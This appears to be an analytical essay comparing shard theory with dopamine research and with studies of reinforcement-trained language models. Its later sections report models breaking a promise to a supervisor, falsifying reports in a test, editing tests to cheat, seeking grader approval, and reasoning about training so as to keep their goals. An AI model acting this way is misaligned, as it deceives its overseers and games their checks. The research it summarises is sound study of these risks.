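The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in October 2022 that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. His evidence was heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of political values is about 0.4. Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few rewards at birth and experience shaped everything else, heritability should fall with age. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood.

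Pope replied that the theory concerns how genes influence values, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in them. Turner has compared values to mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution can hardly have built mathematics into the brain. Genes might affect how fast a region learns or how its connections start out. Byrnes, who also defended the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, expects heritability to rise with age. If people differ in what they find innately rewarding, they will gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. A sheltered child might be disposed towards authoritarian politics but not meet the arguments for it until adulthood.

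These replies deal with the heritability figures, which measure differences between people and provide little evidence about mechanisms. A deeper disagreement remains over whether genes can directly make people fear death. Pope and Turner think they cannot, because the concept of death forms in different neurons in different brains and genes cannot specify which ones. Miller objects that evolution doesn't need to locate the concept, because genetic variants that happen to produce a useful fear will spread whatever the mechanism. Pope accepts this but asks what the mechanism could be, given that innate circuits have to work with concepts the brain has not yet learned. The salt rats show that at least one such mechanism exists for tastes.

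Flagel's two selectively bred lines of rats learned equally well that the lever predicted food, but only one line came to find the lever itself attractive. Both lines had the same reinforcement, so inherited differences must have affected what became attractive. This supports Pope's view that genes can shape values through learning, but it also means that reinforcement history alone does not determine how strong a shard becomes.

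One of the nine theses of shard theory that Lawrence Chan listed is that values depend heavily on the order of experiences and relatively little on the learner's architecture. In a related objection, the 2024 essay argues that a dog given a person's experiences would still end up with a dog's values. A reader answered that the thesis allows for this, because a dog's brain has different rewards and abilities, which change what it learns from experience. Chan's example compared two types of artificial network trained on the same data in the same order. Flagel's rats weaken the reader's answer, since the two lines worked for the same food and were equally able to learn about it, yet differed in what they found attractive.

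### Whether people pursue reward

Seth Herd, who spent 23 years in computational neuroscience studying the reward system, makes a different criticism. In a comment on the 2024 essay, Herd wrote that shard theory is right about how simple artificial networks learn but wrong in important ways about people. Replying to the online question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Herd argued that people do pursue reward, but badly. When a decision matters, they imagine possible outcomes and estimate how rewarding each would be, but they consider only a few vivid ones and average them roughly.

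Herd uses this to explain why most people say they would refuse a machine that simulated a life of perfect happiness. In Herd's view, the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid and painful that it outweighs the pleasure the machine could offer. Another participant replied that many thoughtful people choose what they care about over their own pleasure, and that people can come to pursue a goal for its own sake once they have adopted it. The two explanations are hard to test against each other because a defender of Herd's can say of any sacrifice that the alternative would have felt even worse. A test would require a measure of predicted reward that does not come from the choice itself.

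The two sides also mean different things by reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two demands on the concept of reward. It should be simple enough for innate circuits to supply as a learning signal, and it should be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner accepts reward only as a learning signal. Herd thinks a sufficiently intelligent learner will work out what produces the signal and pursue that.

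Turner thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If reward means pleasure, this is a significant concession. However, mice with extra dopamine worked harder for sugar without showing signs of liking it more, so pursuing something does not always mean pursuing the pleasure it brings.

The idea has a different problem if reward means dopamine bursts. Herd suggests that fun consists of frequent, strong bursts. On the textbook account, a burst signals a prediction error, and without discounting, the errors that follow a cue add up to the reward received minus the reward expected. Someone who gets a reward of 1 has a total error of 0 if they expected 1, and 0.8 if they expected 0.2. A person who pursued prediction errors could therefore increase their total by lowering their own expectations. Herd's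 view is more plausible if people pursue predicted value, which is what a critic estimates.

The best dopamine evidence for Turner's account comes from experiments in which animals could stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Pulses at roughly the frequency of a natural error signal did not act as a reward comparable to food, but pulses at a higher frequency did. A signal can apparently teach an animal without being something the animal seeks. Other experiments found that mice repeat an action after a brief burst, which Turner's account also predicts, since it holds that bursts strengthen actions.

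Herd's account fits other findings better. In Robke's well-fed rats, the dopamine response to a food cue fell at once, as if the rats had re-evaluated what the cue led to. Turner's account better fits habits that persist after a food has lost its value. Animals therefore sometimes act on a fresh estimate of the outcome and sometimes on habits that past rewards have strengthened. These experiments cannot show which of the two guides a person's most important decisions.

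### What the theory would still rule out

Turner accepts that shard theory does not rule out many values or actions, because people have a wide range of values and almost any set could come from some history of reward. That makes the theory difficult to test in anyone whose history is unknown. It remains compatible with the dopamine evidence mainly because it assumes so little about dopamine. The evidence supports its picture of learned influences that depend on context, but older theories of habit also include such influences. The findings on salt, repetition and inherited differences each require an addition to shard theory.

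A theory with all these additions would still have to rule out some possible observations. The most distinctive candidate for a claim that does so is Pope and Turner's, that early values preserve themselves by steering later experience. Akiti's timid mice behave somewhat like this, since their early fear may keep them from learning that an object is harmless.

Researchers could test the claim in genetically identical mice. They would use rewards to teach two groups to value different activities, then give all the mice a long period of free access to both, with equal rewards. If early shards protect themselves, the groups should still differ at the end. If the mice kept sampling both activities and their preferences always converged, that would be evidence against the claim. A lasting difference would be weaker evidence for shard theory, because a simple TD learner that stops exploring too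 soon would also show one. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would have to show that the mice avoided the other activity because they foresaw that it would change what they wanted, as Udell's law student does. Mice probably can't do this, so the part of shard theory that most clearly goes beyond ordinary reinforcement learning may be testable only in people.

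## Which claims about AI systems depend on the brain evidence

Shard theory and Byrnes's model describe the brain, but Pope, Turner and Byrnes also use them to predict how AI systems will behave. If trained networks acquire values much as people do, evidence about dopamine is relevant to those predictions by analogy. It is more directly relevant if engineers build AI that uses the brain's algorithm. Researchers can test many other claims about AI on the networks themselves, without evidence from the brain.

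### Arguing from people to trained networks

Turner has argued that how people work is probabilistic evidence about how AI will work, because whatever makes thinking effective in the real world should shape both brains and engineers' designs. Pope went further in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, describing the main process in human learning as basically the reduction of prediction errors plus reward signals. Pope said that language models learn in a similar way. They first learn to predict text, much as the brain predicts sensory input, and a little reinforcement learning then directs that knowledge toward useful ends.

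Pope also thinks the best way to give AI human values is to copy the process that produces them in people. This could reproduce features of those values that nobody may have thought to ask for, just as a painter copying a painting also reproduces the texture of its brushstrokes, even though a camera would capture its look more exactly.

The strength of the analogy depends on how similarly people and networks learn. Suppose someone is sure that people's values are tied to contexts and, without the analogy, would give even odds that a network's are. If there is an 80 percent chance that networks learn values by the same mechanism as people, the analogy raises the estimate to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent.

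Engineers wrote the algorithms used in language models' reinforcement training, so nobody has to infer how it works. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer gets one score. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, each answer's credit is its score minus the average, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. The update then makes the right answers more likely. In another common method, people compare answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains.

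GRPO's credit resembles a reward prediction error, with the group's average reward as the expectation. But GRPO is not TD learning, because it never learns a value for each moment, so evidence against TD in the brain does little to weaken the analogy. If Coddington and colleagues are right that mice learn by comparing their performance with what they usually achieve, the brain is more like GRPO than the textbook account suggests.

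The evidence for several teaching signals is more damaging. In Greenstreet's model, a mouse strengthens a habit each time it repeats an action, whether or not the action is rewarded. In GRPO, if all eight answers get the same score, each gets zero credit, and the model learns nothing from repeating them. A human habit that outlives its reward is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement training will produce such a habit in a language model. The model's earlier training to predict text doesn't use reward, but at that stage the model is copying what people wrote rather than repeating its own choices.

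Pope accepts that the brain uses more than one signal. In the interview, Pope adopted Byrnes's explanation of the rats that suddenly wanted salt, but didn't think it made the brain very different from a trained network. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* describes a method that labels training text by how good the behaviour in it is, so that a user can later ask for good behaviour. Pope imagined further labels for politeness or factual accuracy, which a simple program could switch on and off much as a rat's innate circuits switch on its interest in salt. Engineers could build such a system, but a reinforcement stage that reduces everything to one score does not work this way.

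The analogy with the brain is still a good reason to look for values that depend on context in networks. It is much less useful for predicting what those values will be or how firmly training will fix them, and direct tests of networks can now answer some of those questions better.

### What the builders of a brain-like AI would have to decide

Byrnes's claims are about future AI systems that use the brain's learning algorithm, whether engineers copy it or reinvent it. If he is wrong about the algorithm, his forecast of such a system's goals may be wrong too.

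The designers of a household robot that learns from reward alone must decide what counts as a reward, perhaps a clean floor or an approving voice, and how much less a later reward is worth. If the robot also needed a separate learning signal for threats, they would have to choose which sights and sounds it treats as dangerous before it has any experience, how threatening an unfamiliar object seems, and what makes its fear fade. A robot that was too wary, like Akiti's timid mice, would never collect the experience it needed to correct itself, and tests in a familiar laboratory might not reveal the problem. The designers would also have to send each signal to the right part of the system, because the same signal could have opposite effects on learning in different parts, as dopamine does in the striatum.

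A teaching signal for habits would complicate the most obvious way to correct bad behaviour, which is to change the reward. Suppose the robot has learned to skip a safety check, and skipping has a value of 1 and a habit strength of 1. The designers then penalise each skip with a reward of −1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The score for skipping is its value plus w times its habit strength, and the robot skips unless this score is below 0.

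| Penalties so far | Score without a habit teacher | Score if w = 0.8 | Score if w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Stopped | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Stopped | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| Many | Stopped | Stopped | 0.20 |

In the last column the robot never stops skipping the check, although it has learned that skipping is bad. The designers would need a penalty larger than 1.2, or would have to make the robot do the check until that also became a strong habit. Byrnes considers the choice of reward function a large part of the solution to making brain-like AI safe. With a habit teacher, a better reward function might not change the robot's behavior if it is introduced after the habit has formed.

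Engineers might leave the habit teaching signal out of AI systems. Byrnes argues that general intelligence requires only part of the brain's machinery, and notes that a man born without a cerebellum could hold a job. But in Greenstreet's simulations, a learner with both the habit and reward signals eventually outperformed one with the reward signal alone, so developers competing on performance would have a reason to include both.

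Designers using Namboodiri's model would also have to choose which events are meaningful enough to make the system look back for causes. If the system learned more from each reward when rewards were rarer, as Burke's mice did, a single mistaken reward would do more harm when rewards were rare.

Byrnes's main warning does not depend on these details. He expects developers to choose whatever reward function produces impressive results, and thinks the default outcome is a capable system that is callously indifferent to people. The warning requires only that built-in signals shape the system's goals, which is consistent with every major account of dopamine. Separate teaching signals would give designers more signals to get right.

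### Traits that nobody rewarded

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes behaviour that the reward doesn't target. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, arithmetic questions with four possible answers and a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They trained separate copies of the model with hints that were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

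Suppose the model cannot do the arithmetic and the hints are right half the time, so it is right 50 percent of the time when it follows them. When it ignores the hint and picks at random from the other three answers, it is right only 17 percent of the time, because the hint must be wrong and the pick must be right. If half its answers follow the hint, a third of all its answers are right. An update that makes every right answer 20 percent more likely and every wrong one 10 percent less likely then raises the share of its answers that follow the hint from 50 to 52.5 percent.

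Soubki and colleagues describe this with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology:

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here ω is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and s is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not. In the example, the covariance is 0.525 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is the same 2.5 points. The equation takes this simple form when the trait can be read from the answer itself.

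After 100 updates, the researchers tested the models on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The sum of the changes the equation predicted over training closely matched the measured changes.

This is direct evidence for shard theory's claim that reward strengthens whatever accompanied success. It does not show that the model came to value agreement, since the hints were useful evidence during training and relying on them would have helped a weak model. The experiment also used only one small model, with three training runs for each level of hint accuracy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has since introduced a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

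### Whether models pursue what their graders reward

As Turner argued in 2022, a model can reliably earn reward without representing reward. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a model wants to please its grader, the process that scores its answers, because a model that wants to do what its developers intend acts the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives by changing what a model believed about the grader.

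Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, so the model could not learn how to act by imitating an AI in the text. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and give the answer the testers seemed to want.

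The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
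|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when they said that the grader rewarded honesty. Those same documents said that the leadership preferred a finished task, but the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

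Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed little. They also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. For one style preference, the average shift towards the grader's choice was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the one that cheated.

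These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can train a model to seek a grader's approval. Turner's argument allows for this when thinking about reward helps a model earn it, as thinking about the grader probably did for o3, so the results don't refute his argument. But they undermine any reassurance that trained models will care about the task and ignore the score.

The online essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* casts doubt on explanations that attribute goals to such models, and describes Anthropic's Opus as obeying an overpowering urge. A fixed urge cannot easily explain why the late o3 behaved so differently when only its information about the grader's and the leadership's preferences changed. But the experiment does not show whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.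 The evidence of a trend is also limited to a single training run and mostly short coding tasks.

Some evidence comes from studying the networks' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for environments where cheating is easy and environments where it is not. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This tests whether an internal signal affects behaviour, as silencing dopamine neurons does, but researchers can read and change a network's activity far more completely than a brain's.

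A model can also be wrong about what earns reward. In March 2026, OpenAI described how a model might correctly recognise a test of its alignment yet conclude that graders reward following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Learning to cheat for reward can also make models more misaligned in situations unlike their training, as happened in a 2025 Anthropic study that Højmark and colleagues cite.

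### Models that think about their own training

The claim that an agent's values lead it to steer its later experience in ways that preserve those values may be testable in language models, though it seemed testable only in people. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasons, without prompting, that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and takes this into account when deciding how to act. Udell's law student reasons in much the same way.

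Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests that did not mention training. The model seemed to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals for later. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's developer used reinforcement learning to train it in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces.

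The transcripts show that a model can reason this way, but not that the reasoning protects its existing goal. To test this, researchers could continue training matched copies of the model towards a new goal, suppress the reasoning in half of them, and compare how much of the old goal each group keeps.

### How far each claim rests on dopamine

The table starts with the claims that depend most on what dopamine does in the brain.

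| Claim | Dependence on dopamine evidence | What would change the verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A brain-like AI will do something exactly when the thought of it has positive valence | Heavy | Proof that a value-free habit signal can override valence |
| People's values form when reward strengthens thoughts in particular contexts | Moderate | Evidence that repetition or innate appetites do most of the work |
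| Trained networks acquire values much as people do | Moderate, but falling as direct tests accumulate | Networks and people responding differently to similar histories of reward |
| A brain-like AI with a carelessly chosen reward will be indifferent to people | Slight | Evidence that innate signals do not shape what animals want |
| A trained network's values can protect themselves from further training | None | Copies that reason about training changing as much as copies that do not |
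| Reinforcement learning strengthens traits that nobody rewarded | None | Failure to find the effect in larger models |
| Reinforcement learning can make a model pursue its grader's approval | None | Failure to find the effect in other training runs |
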